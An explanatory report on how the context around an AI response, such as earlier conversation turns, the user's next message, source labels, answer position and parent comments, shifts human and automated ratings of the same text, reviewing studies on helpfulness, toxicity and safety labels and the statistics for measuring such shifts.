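# How surrounding context changes ratings of identical AI responses

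## What raters judge and what surrounds it

Ratings of AI responses are judgements of how good or how safe a response is. Developers rely on them because most open-ended requests have no answer key. No program can compute whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone or whether medical advice is too blunt. The *rater* that assigns the score, label or preference may be a paid annotator, a member of the public, a specialist in attacking models, or another language model, called an *automated judge*. Developers use the ratings to train new models, rank existing ones and support claims that a model is safe to release.

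Raters see a response with its prompt, often with a longer conversation, and sometimes with an author's name, an earlier score or a competing response. Changing any of these may change the rating, even when the response stays the same. Some of these rating changes are correct, because a response can suit one question and not another. The rest are errors, and they affect anything that uses the ratings.

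### Collecting ratings and using them

The simplest rating is a single score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers graded model outputs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same outputs for ten possible errors, from factual mistakes to unreasonable refusals, answering yes or no to each. Safety labels usually offer two options as well, safe or unsafe. For attack-success scores, a rater decides whether an attempt by a red-teamer (a person or program that tries to make a model produce what its developers forbid) worked.

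Pairwise preferences require less precision, because the rater only reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The largest public collection comes from Arena, a website formerly named LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns which models they were. By June 2026 Arena had gathered more than 82 million votes.

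Much of this material is used to train *reward models*, networks that learn to predict which response raters would prefer. A reward model then scores new responses while another model trains, so that no person has to read them. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used more than a million human comparisons for it. Programs that check answers automatically can now supply the reward for some tasks, but *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still uses a preference reward model for open-ended quality, where no such checker exists. The votes behind a ranking can also become training data. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image generators on about five million pairwise votes from Arena.

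Leaderboards are the other major use of preferences, and the margins on them are thin. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Arena's rankings, the first-placed model had 1527 points and the tenth had 1501. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* reports that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change which model leads Chatbot Arena, the site's original leaderboard. Developers use labels even more directly in safety reports, which describe a model's risks and give the rates of responses labeled unsafe and attacks labeled successful. If raters become stricter about borderline cases, the published rate rises even though the model has not changed.

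### The parts of transcript context

*Transcript context* means everything the rater sees besides the response being judged. An invented case, which this report calls "the coffee transcript", has all the usual parts. It is based on an example in *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024).

A user mentions a recent diagnosis of high blood pressure and asks for a low-salt breakfast. The assistant suggests porridge. The user then asks, "Is coffee good for you?", and the assistant replies, "Yes, coffee is good for you. It contains antioxidants and helps you stay alert." The user thanks the assistant and plans to drink four cups a day. The response to rate is the reply about coffee, and the rater is instructed to judge its helpfulness. On the rater's screen, the reply is labeled "Model B" and appears to the right of a longer answer from another model, along with a previous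 rater's score of 4 out of 5.

| Part of the context | In the coffee transcript | A change that leaves the response intact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Is coffee good for you?" | "Is coffee good for most people?" |
| Earlier turns | The diagnosis and the breakfast | No earlier turns at all |
| Later turns | A plan to drink four cups a day | A plan to ask a doctor |
| Source label (a statement, true or false, of who wrote the response) | "Model B" | "Registered dietitian" |
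| Earlier score | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Other answers and their order | Second, after a longer answer | First |
| Instructions | Judge helpfulness | Mark as safe or unsafe |

### Holding the response fixed

To measure how context affects a rating, an experimenter has to keep the response identical and change only what surrounds it. This is the *fixed-response design*, and it has two forms.

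In a between-rater design, the experimenter randomly assigns each person to read the coffee reply either with or without the diagnosis, then compares the two groups' ratings. Because each rater sees only one version, nobody can remember the other or guess what the experiment is about. The drawback is noise, because some raters are harsher than others, and only large groups even this out.

In a within-rater design, the same person scores both versions, so the rater's personal harshness affects both scores and cancels out when they are compared. But raters may remember the first version. Someone who gave the reply a 4 on Monday may repeat the 4 on Tuesday to be consistent, or may notice that only the diagnosis is new and conclude that it must matter. Experimenters therefore separate the two showings with time and other items, and counterbalance the order so that half the raters see each version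 first. Memory is easier to control with automated judges, as long as each judgement runs in a fresh session with no record of the last.

Both forms need a control in which nothing changes, because raters are inconsistent even without a change in context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. An experimenter who doesn't measure this inconsistency will attribute some of it to the context.

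Malaviya and colleagues used this kind of design. They took questions that leave out something important about the user, had models answer them with no further information, and had raters compare pairs of these answers. Some human raters saw only the question. Others also saw invented follow-up questions and user replies, covering details such as whether the user has hypertension. Each person worked in only one condition, and three people judged each pair. Five automated judges did the same task with and without the extra context.

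Without context, the automated judges preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%, with ties making up the rest; with context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%. Their preferred model also changed in the other two pairs, though one of those had been a virtual tie without context. Human raters preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by similar margins without context (49% to 40%) and with it (51% to 41%), and their overall favourite did not change in any of the three pairs. A weakness of the human comparison is that raters in the context condition first had to check each answer against every stated need of the user, so they received a new task along with the new information. Hosking and colleagues found that such checklists matter by themselves, since raters' overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when they had looked for those errors first.

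Other research removes context from the model instead of the rater, which tests how context affects the response itself. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (August 2026), Tannenbaum took 180 real multi-turn conversations and had one model answer the last user message twice, once with the whole conversation and once with that message alone. An automated judge then decided whether the two answers differed materially, meaning that the difference could change what the user does, such as a different recommendation or a refusal in place of an answer, and not just tone or detail. After weighting to match the full pool of conversations, 44.7% of the pairs differed materially (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). Answers written with the whole conversation also scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of how well they satisfied the request.

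Unlike in the fixed-response design, the judge here saw the full conversation every time, and the response varied. The 44.7% therefore doesn't measure how often a rater would change a verdict on the same text. It is also probably too high as an estimate of the missing turns' effect, because the model wrote only one answer per condition, and two answers to an identical input can differ materially by chance. Tannenbaum acknowledges that the study didn't measure this variation. The study does establish that earlier turns often hold information a good answer depends on. In a third condition, the model saw the last message plus a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. The average quality gap almost disappeared, although 30.8% of answers still differed materially from the full-conversation version. A rater who sees only the last message may therefore be missing information that affects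 quality.

### Warranted and unwarranted shifts

A *warranted shift* is a change in rating that is correct because the context is relevant to what the rating measures. An *unwarranted shift* is a change caused by context that is irrelevant to what the rating measures. These definitions can be hard to apply.

A rater who knows nothing about the user might give the reply "coffee is good for you" a 4 for helpfulness. A rater who knows the user has been diagnosed with high blood pressure has good reason to rate it lower, because caffeine can raise blood pressure and the reply ignores the fact about the user that matters most. The lower rating is warranted if the scale measures helpfulness to this user, but it would be an error if the scale measured grammar. Factual accuracy is harder to judge because "you" can mean people in general or the person asking. The diagnosis doesn't change whether the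 claim is true of people in general, though it might change whether it is true of this user. The transcript doesn't settle which meaning is right, so the instructions to raters have to. Whether a change in rating is warranted therefore depends on what the rating is meant to measure, and a study that doesn't specify this cannot show that its raters were wrong.

A rating can shift in the right direction but by the wrong amount. For a reader with mildly raised blood pressure, dropping from 4 to 3 is a different judgement from dropping from 4 to 1, and no formula gives the correct drop. Ratings can at least be checked for consistency, because a helpfulness rating for an unknown user ought to be an average over the users who might be asking. Suppose a third of them have high blood pressure, and the reply deserves a 2 for them and a 4.5 for everyone else. The rating for an unknown user should then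 be about 3.7, and learning that the user doesn't have high blood pressure should raise it. If raters lower the score both when told that the user has high blood pressure and when told that the user doesn't, relevance can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps any mention of health makes them stricter.

One change of context can also produce both kinds of shift at once. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time, and marked them as irrelevant. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The swapped and genuine responses were different texts, so this is not a strict fixed-response comparison, but there is no obvious reason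 why the swapped ones should contain more false statements. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression and let it influence their specific judgements.

### Measuring a shift

The basic measure for numerical scores is the *mean paired difference*, which is the average of each item's score with the context minus its score without it. It gives the direction and size of the average shift, but it can hide opposing changes, since a two-point gain on one response cancels a two-point loss on another.

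The *flip rate* is the share of items whose label or preferred answer changes when only the context changes. It includes changes that cancel out in the mean. Suppose raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without the earlier turns. Eight labels change from safe to unsafe and six change from unsafe to safe, so the unsafe rate rises by only two points, but the flip rate is 14%. If the same raters change 10% of their labels when they rate the same items again in the same context, the context accounts for about four of those 14 points.

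Malaviya and colleagues measure agreement among raters with *percentage agreement*, the share of raters who chose the majority label, averaged over items. An item scores 100% if all three raters choose the same label and 67% if two do. With three raters and two labels, the average can't fall below 67%, even if every rater is guessing.

*Fleiss's kappa* corrects for chance. Let P be the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over items, and let Pe be the share that would agree by luck, which is the sum of the squared frequencies of the labels. Then

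kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

If 90% of all labels are "safe", Pe is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Raters who agree on 82% of pairs then have a kappa of 0, and raters who agree on 91% have a kappa of only 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither agreement measure shows whose ratings are right. When Malaviya and colleagues added context, agreement among automated judges rating GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 68% to 78%, plausibly because the context gave the judges something relevant to agree about. But a false source label could also raise agreement, by leading raters to make the same mistake.

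### A preference model with a context term

Most leaderboards and reward models turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength q and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference. Adding one term, b, makes room for context:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB + b)))

Here b is the advantage that context gives A, such as first place on the screen or a flattering label. If the two answers are equally good, qA − qB is zero and the probability that raters pick A depends only on b. With b = 0.4, that probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%.

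The same b matters less when the answers are far apart in quality. If A is better by 2, b raises its chance of winning from 88% to 92%. In a close contest, b can reverse the result, so that A wins 52% of the time even if it is worse by 0.3. Contests at the top of a leaderboard are close. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, b = 0.4 is worth about 70 points, well over twice the gap between first and tenth place in November. For comparison, Ban and colleagues gained 69 points by retraining an image generator.

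An advantage of that size distorts a ranking most when the same model keeps getting it. This is why Arena stresses in its *FAQ* that only votes on anonymous models count. Arena also adds terms to its Bradley–Terry model to control for style. Others include a term for position. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) uses the formula above, with b as the effect of appearing as answer A, and excludes that effect from its reported win rates. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data-analysis agents, controls for position in a similar way.

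Leaving out the position term causes errors that are easy to miss. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who responds to quality with a strength of 1 and also favours the first answer with b = 1, in a dataset where the better answer comes first 40% of the time. A model without b gives an estimate of 0.53 for the judge's response to quality, so position bias makes the judge look about half as sensitive to quality as it is. Averaging over swapped orders does not fully correct this. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions with human votes to compare against, a fit without position ranked claude-v1 first, while adding position put GPT-4 first, as the human votes did.

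Reward models normally have no b. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard formula, in which the preference depends only on the prompt and the two responses. If raters favoured answers with an expert's name on them, the reward model can only learn to score the wording that tended to go with the name more highly, because the name itself is not part of its input.

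A fitted b also doesn't show whether the shift was warranted. The diagnosis in the coffee transcript would be a reason to prefer an answer that warns about caffeine over one that does not, but a model that includes the diagnosis as context would count that preference in b like any other.

### Three explanations for a shift

One explanation for why identical responses get different ratings is that raters use *context as evidence*. The diagnosis helps them judge how useful the reply is, and a pharmacologist's name makes an unchecked dose more likely to be correct. If so, ratings should shift more when the context is more relevant. The shifts should shrink when raters can verify the answer themselves, and a label should stop affecting ratings once raters learn that it was assigned at random.

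Raters may instead use *context as a shortcut* in place of reading and checking. Hosking and colleagues found something similar with tone. When they had models write assertively, crowdworkers marked 2.2% of the answers as factually wrong, while the researchers' own careful check of a subset found errors in 24.6%. For ordinary answers, the figures were 4.3% and 20.3%. Tone is part of the response rather than its context, but a name or an earlier score could save a tired rater the same effort. If so, ratings should shift most where checking is slow, and even cues unrelated to quality, such as position on the screen, should affect them.

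The remaining possibility is that raters *form preferences only when asked*, from whatever is in front of them, so the context has no settled judgement to disturb. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that how choices are displayed influences preferences, and that preferences can drift as people label many examples in a row, although the models trained on those labels treat each one as independent. This account predicts high flip rates even when the context stays the same, especially for bland exchanges and contested values. Some shifts would also be hard to call errors, since the rater had no earlier opinion to depart from.

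## Showing human raters more or less of the conversation

Reading ten turns to judge one reply is slow and tiring, so many annotation projects show raters the reply with only the message before it, or with no context at all. Several experiments measure how this affects ratings, mostly by giving the same text to people who see different amounts of the conversation around it.

### Earlier turns

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 40 conversations between two people, one looking for a film to watch and the other recommending some. The recommender stands in for an AI system. Crowdworkers rated one response from each conversation after reading none, some or all of the earlier turns. For each response, three workers judged whether the film fitted the request (*relevance*, yes or no), and three workers rated its *usefulness* to the user as very, somewhat or not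 useful.

Workers who saw no earlier turns gave the highest ratings on both questions. If the user's last message only asks for something similar, a worker who can't see the original request can't judge whether the recommended film fits it. Siro and colleagues think raters tend to approve a response when they have no grounds to object.

Workers who saw no earlier turns and workers who saw all of them gave the same relevance label to 61% of the responses, a flip rate of 39%, and the same usefulness label to only 15%. Nobody rated the responses twice in the same condition, so chance is the only baseline, and a rough one. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no labels match about half the time if yes and no are equally common, so 61% for relevance is not far above chance. Two unrelated sets of three-way labels, as used for usefulness, match at least a third of the time if both use the three labels in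 the same proportions. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain a match of 15%, and the workers who saw the whole conversation were probably using the scale differently.

Agreement among workers in the same condition also changed in different directions. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Fleiss's kappa but for pairs of raters.

| What workers saw before the response | Relevance | Usefulness |
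|---|---|---|
| No earlier turns | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some earlier turns | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All earlier turns | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| A GPT-4 summary of the earlier turns | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wants | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The user's own first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Relevance ratings improve when workers see more of the conversation. The users in these conversations usually say early on what kind of film they want and then stick to it, so each extra turn makes it more likely that all three workers find the request and check the film against it.

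Usefulness ratings are harder to interpret because the workers who gave them also saw the user's next message, which the relevance workers did not. Users often judge the recommendation in that message, so workers who see little else can agree by following it. The full conversation may then contradict it. For example, a user might mention having seen a film, then reply that they will watch it when the recommender suggests it anyway. A worker who reads only the reply will call the recommendation useful. A worker who reads everything has a reason for each answer and no instruction on which reason should take priority. The three-way scale probably also lowers the match between conditions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between relevance and usefulness comes from the questions themselves.

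The last three rows of the table come from an attempt to reduce how much workers had to read. The GPT-4 summary recovered less than half of the agreement on relevance that the full conversation had added, and workers complained that summaries left out the user's emotions. Tannenbaum's short summaries did better, nearly closing the quality gap, but they were given to a model that was writing answers. For workers rating responses, the simplest method worked best. It used a phrase search to find the message in which the user first says what they want, and showed that message above the response. This produced higher agreement than showing the whole conversation.

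However, high agreement may only mean that the workers all relied on the same sentence. Workers who saw the user's first request rated 60% of the responses not useful, compared with 45% of the same responses for workers who saw the summary. Siro and colleagues concede that when workers saw the first request, the label they agreed on may not always have been the most accurate.

### The user's next message

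Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) isolated the effect of the user's reaction in a companion study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to read each of 100 film recommendations with or without the user's next message. The workers scored relevance, usefulness, interestingness and quality of explanation on a slider from 0 to 100.

When raters could see the reaction, the median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56, while the median for interestingness rose from 37 to 50. The medians for relevance and explanation quality fell only slightly, relevance from 71 to 65 and explanation quality from 25 to 22. The changes in the mean were statistically significant for usefulness and interestingness, but not for relevance or explanation quality.

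The drop in usefulness scores looks largely warranted. A film can fit a request perfectly and still be useless to someone who saw it last week, and raters can learn that only from the user's next message. When workers didn't see that message, their usefulness scores were much like their relevance scores, apparently because they had nothing else to base them on. When they did see it, the correlation between their usefulness scores and two experts' ratings of user satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66. If the experts also read the message, some of that increase is automatic, since both groups would be relying on the same evidence.

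Relevance measures whether the recommendation fits what the user asked for, which does not depend on the user's later reaction. Yet some workers gave high relevance scores to films that did not fit the request because the user accepted them, and low scores to films that did fit because the user disliked something else about them. These workers seem to have used the reaction as a shortcut instead of judging relevance themselves. Kappa for relevance fell from 0.70 to 0.57, and the correlation between the workers' relevance scores and the expert ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Because the errors went in both directions, they almost completely cancelled out in the average.

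The same thing could happen with the coffee transcript. A rater might take the user's thanks as a sign that the reply was good, even though the user has no way of knowing that it ignored their blood pressure.

Siro and colleagues also argue that seeing the reaction helps raters agree on difficult requests. They split the responses at the median level of disagreement. Of the roughly 50 most disputed responses, 18 to 25, depending on the question, moved into the low-disagreement half when raters saw the reaction. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if they split each condition at its own median, about 25 of the 50 would move by chance. Over all 100 responses, agreement (kappa) fell on three of the four questions.

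Hiding the user's reaction can also deprive raters of information they need, as later work on automated judges suggests. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied real conversations where only one of two revised answers addressed the user's complaint. A judge that did not see the complaint preferred the answer that addressed it in just 34% to 54% of cases.

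### Invented details about the user

Siro and colleagues hid parts of full conversations, whereas Malaviya and colleagues took single questions and added the conversation that might have followed. Of 3,580 questions from five collections that developers use to test models, three language models agreed that 1,881 needed more information to be answered well. The models then wrote an average of just over nine follow-up questions for each, with possible answers. For instance, someone who asks for a five-day Swiss itinerary might have a small or large budget and might travel alone or with a family. When 251 people checked a sample, they judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important, so perhaps a quarter of the added context was unimportant.

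Three pairs of models then answered the questions, and people and automated judges picked the better answer in three settings:

- **No context.** Models and raters see only the question.
- **Context for raters.** The models still see only the question, but the raters also see the invented details.
- **Context for both.** The models see the details before they answer, and the raters see them too.

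Only the first two settings hold the answers fixed. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions won by each model, followed by ties.

| Models | Raters | No context | Context for raters | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | 40, 49, ties 11 | 41, 51, ties 9 | 53, 33, ties 14 |
| | Automated judges | 39, 53, ties 8 | 54, 46, ties 0 | 68, 32, ties 0 |
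| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B | People | 59, 38, ties 4 | 46, 36, ties 18 | 56, 24, ties 20 |
| | Automated judges | 47, 47, ties 6 | 45, 55, ties 1 | 75, 24, ties 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Jamba-1.5-Large | People | 39, 54, ties 7 | 37, 50, ties 13 | 49, 34, ties 16 |
| | Automated judges | 55, 39, ties 6 | 47, 53, ties 0 | 64, 36, ties 0 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can flip the ranking of two models. When the answers are kept the same, context flips the rankings of automated judges but not those of people. Two human rankings do reverse when both the models and the raters are given context, with GPT-4o overtaking Gemini and Gemma overtaking Jamba. But the models wrote different answers in that case, and GPT-4o and Gemma probably made better use of the added details, so these reversals are little evidence of how context affects raters.

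People may have responded to the context even though the totals of their ratings stayed stable. Each pair had only 100 questions per setting, and the totals exclude questions without a majority verdict, so a win rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Changes on individual questions could also have cancelled out. For Claude against Llama, ties rose from 4% to 18%, which is too large a change to attribute to sampling.

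The automated judges did the opposite and almost stopped declaring ties. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people stop preferring one answer when both meet the user's needs well enough, while automated judges check the needs one by one and choose based on a small difference. People in the context conditions also filled in a checklist of needs first, which may have led to more ties, because someone who has just given two answers nearly identical marks has a good reason to call a tie.

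Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when only the raters received context, but none of the three increases was statistically significant. Human agreement rose significantly only for Claude against Llama, by about 9 points, when both the raters and the models received context. Agreement among automated judges rose significantly for every pair of models, by 8 to 11 points when the answers were held fixed.

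Raters also explained their choices in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into surface reasons, such as style, length, tone or clarity, and content reasons, such as correctness, completeness or relevance. When raters saw context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This is consistent with raters falling back on style when they lack information about the user. But content reasons also include how well an answer follows the context, which raters can cite only when they see context, so part of the fall would have happened even if they cared about style as much as before.

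In a further test, GPT-4o answered questions with no information about the user, and Gemini-1.5-Pro scored how relevant each answer was to different kinds of people. The same answers scored higher for Western readers than for others, higher for people on middle and high incomes than for people on low ones, and higher for young and middle-aged adults than for children or older people. On a sample of 75 questions, human scores correlated fairly well with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28). If these scores are roughly right, a rater who knows nothing about the user and pictures someone like themselves will score answers too generously or too harshly, depending on the rater's own age, culture and income.

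### Toxicity with and without the parent comment

Researchers have run such experiments longest in content moderation. The texts are mostly comments by people, not AI responses, but the design is the same, and labeling a comment "toxic" (roughly, rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion) is similar to labeling a response "unsafe". The context is usually the *parent comment*, the one being replied to.

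Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. The share of comments labeled toxic was 4.4% without context and 6.4% with it. The difference looks small partly because context changed labels in both directions. Nine comments were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it, so 5.2% of the labels changed. Context can make a comment like "Great argument!" seem toxic if it shows that the comment is a reply to someone calling another person stupid.

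Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rise is statistically significant, but nine labels changing one way and four the other is weak evidence that context pushes labels in a particular direction. If context were equally likely to push a label either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. They also labeled two larger sets of 10,000 comments each, and found 1.5% toxic in the set shown with context and 0.6% in the set shown without it. That difference is much larger than chance would explain, but the two sets contain different comments, so it doesn't show how context changes ratings of the same comment.

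A year later the effect seemed to reverse. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments on news articles that crowdworkers had already rated alone, and had new raters judge each one alongside its parent comment. The share of raters who found a comment toxic stayed the same for 66% of comments, fell for 24% and rose for 10%. Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with the 2020 paper, in which they say most raters also found fewer comments toxic with context, but the tables in that paper show a rise in both datasets.

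*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) also found fewer abusive ratings when annotators saw context, using a tighter design. The same group of annotators rated about 8,000 tweets twice, three months apart, first seeing each tweet alone and then with up to five preceding tweets. The share of tweets rated abusive fell from 18% to 10%, according to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a later paper on detecting abuse.

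### Why the toxic share rises in some studies and falls in others

A good part of the disagreement may come from how many comments were toxic to begin with. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reexamined the tweets and found that labels changed on 12% of them, with 81% of those changes going from toxic to non-toxic. Since 18% of the tweets were initially labeled toxic, context removed the label from roughly 54% of the toxic tweets and added it to about 3% of the others. The Wikipedia comments show a similar pattern, though the numbers are tiny: 4 of 11 toxic comments lost the label and 9 of 239 others gained it. In both studies, toxic comments were much more likely to lose the label than clean ones were to gain it. But the Wikipedia sample had so many more clean comments that context added more toxic labels than it removed.

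If the rates from the tweets held everywhere, context would remove as many toxic labels as it added in a collection where about 5% of comments start out labeled toxic. It would raise the toxic share in collections that start below that level and lower it in those that start above. The Wikipedia sets started at 4.4% and 0.6%, and both rose. The tweets started at 18% and the news comments at about 7%, and both fell. Four collections are a weak test, and the real rates surely differ between Wikipedia and Twitter. Still, the studies could report opposite changes in the total even if context affected individual comments the same way in each.

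The effect of context also depends on the kind of language. In a sample of the tweets, Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that labels mostly changed to non-toxic when the surrounding conversation was neutral, and that many of these tweets used swear words only for emphasis, as in a complaint about a breakfast pastry with the wrong filling. Such swearing looks more toxic without the conversation, while sarcasm and polite sentences that endorse an insult look less toxic.

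The studies also changed things other than the context. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing longer threads, workers began to ignore the context. To make workers read it, the researchers added a question about whether the parent comment was more or less toxic than the reply. The question may have worked, but it also prompted workers to look for toxicity, which could by itself raise the number of comments they labeled toxic. The tweet raters always saw the version without context first, so anything that changed over the three months, such as growing tolerance of bad language, would look like an effect of context.

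The news comments have the most serious problem, because the raters who saw context were different people from those who didn't, and the two panels differed in size. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reanalyzed 9,903 of these replies and found that the original raters, without the parent comment, called 7.2% toxic, while the later raters, who saw it, called 1.2% toxic. The later panels had five raters. Xenos and colleagues say the original ones had ten, but Yue and Vance report that most comments in the full collection have four. They count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic, which means two out of four or three out of five. If one person in five would find a reply toxic, a panel of four would label it toxic 18% of the time and a panel of five only 6%. If the same rule applied to the later raters, panel size alone could account for much of the drop.

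Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found that context can change individual toxicity labels without changing the overall share of toxic labels. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Jewish people, and had GPT-4o write a comment before and after each post, once in a hostile version and once in a harmless one. Annotators rated the posts alone and later in context. The share rated toxic was 40.0% both times, but the labels that changed mostly became toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and mostly became non-toxic for posts about the other five groups. The overall share stayed the same partly because the same posts were given both hostile and harmless contexts.

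### Whether replies follow the tone of their parents

Context can also change how labels relate to each other. Yue and Vance compared how often replies to toxic comments and replies to civil comments were labeled toxic. Among people who saw only the reply, replies to toxic comments were labeled toxic 2.48 times as often as replies to civil ones. Among people who also saw the parent comment, the ratio was 3.36. Language models' ratios fell when they saw the parent comment, from 1.46 to 1.24 for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 1.67 to 1.28 for Gemma, and from 1.70 to 0.98 for Qwen, whose labels then showed almost no link.

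The comparison is clean for the models because each one labeled the same replies with and without the parent comment. Part of the explanation seems to be contrast, since a rude reply apparently stands out less next to a rude comment. Of the replies that people considered toxic, Haiku flagged 73% when the parent was civil and 69% when the parent was also toxic, while Qwen flagged 27% and 17%.

The part of the finding about human raters is less secure. It compares the same two mismatched panels, and the raters with context called so few replies toxic that the ratio of 3.36 depends on little more than a hundred of them. A stricter threshold alone also raises the ratio. When Yue and Vance required 80% of the original raters to call a comment toxic, instead of 30%, the ratio rose from 1.96 to 3.72, although none of those raters had seen a parent comment. People may recognize an insult better when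 they know what it answers, but a stricter panel would produce the same increase.

### Which rating was right

A fixed-response design can show that a rating changed, but not which of the two ratings was correct. When Xenos and colleagues test toxicity detectors, they assume that the rating made with more context is correct, and use as ground truth only the labels from raters who saw the parent comment.

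Anuchitanukul and colleagues had one of their team read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed and decide why. In 55% of cases, the context was necessary to understand the tweet. In 21%, the first label was a mistake the annotators could have avoided without context, so the second label was better only because they had looked again. In 10%, the second label was the mistake, possibly because the tone of the surrounding tweets had misled the annotators. The remaining 14% were unclear. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because they come from a single reader who knew both labels and could see the context. But if they are even roughly right, close to half of the changes did not come from context correcting a misunderstanding.

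A better answer needs a standard from outside the experiment. For usefulness, the obvious standard is the user's own rating, but *Context Does Matter* had no ratings from the people who had asked for a film. Malaviya and colleagues could not have collected any, because their users were hypothetical. For toxicity, Suvarna and colleagues treat the labels of annotators from the targeted group as correct. Annotators from outside the group disagreed with them on 27.5% of posts. Adding context brought the two groups' labels closer together on posts about Asian and Black people, but moved them further apart on posts about the other six groups.

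## Safety ratings when the user's situation is stated

Safety ratings of AI responses have a clearer standard than toxicity ratings, where researchers had to choose whose label counts as correct. A safety rater usually has to judge whether the response would do harm, which depends on who receives it, what they want it for and where they are. A rater who changes a label after learning these things is often correcting it, so safety labels are the clearest case where a shift in ratings is warranted.

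The user's situation can matter because the user means to hurt someone else. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive refusals, contrasts a nutritionist who teaches clients about balanced diets with an advertiser who cherry-picks facts about them to sell a fad product. For *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), annotators took instructions that are harmless from most people and named the kind of user who would make a helpful answer dangerous. For example, an annotator would pair "What's the best way to start a fire quickly?" with a user who has a criminal record for arson. The advice can also hurt the user, as in the coffee transcript, where someone with high blood pressure plans to drink four cups a day.

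### People judging queries in safe and unsafe contexts

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a stated situation changes people's safety judgments. It paired each of 450 potentially unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench with two contexts, one meant to make answering safe and one meant to make it unsafe. About 21 crowdworkers labeled each of the 900 combinations safe or unsafe, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page.

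The contexts follow *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, information should move only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. A patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to inform a specialist, but not the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence). Changing one parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. PrivaCI's *CI Washing Bingo*, a guide to common misuses of the theory, lists leaving out any of the five as a mistake.

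The parameters are a useful template for experimenters because whoever writes the contexts must state who is asking and on what terms, so the safe and unsafe versions of a query differ in known ways. But contextual integrity is a theory about the norms of sharing information, while safety is about harm. A calorie plan can injure a teenager without breaking any privacy norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that research on language models adopts contextual integrity without its fundamental tenets.

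Sun and colleagues chose the number of raters by *power analysis*, which calculates how many observations an experiment needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With 21 votes in each of two contexts, for example, a standard test detects a change from 30% "safe" to 70% "safe" about three times in four. With three votes in each, a common number in annotation projects, even a change from all "safe" to all "unsafe" gives a p-value of 0.1 on an exact test, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

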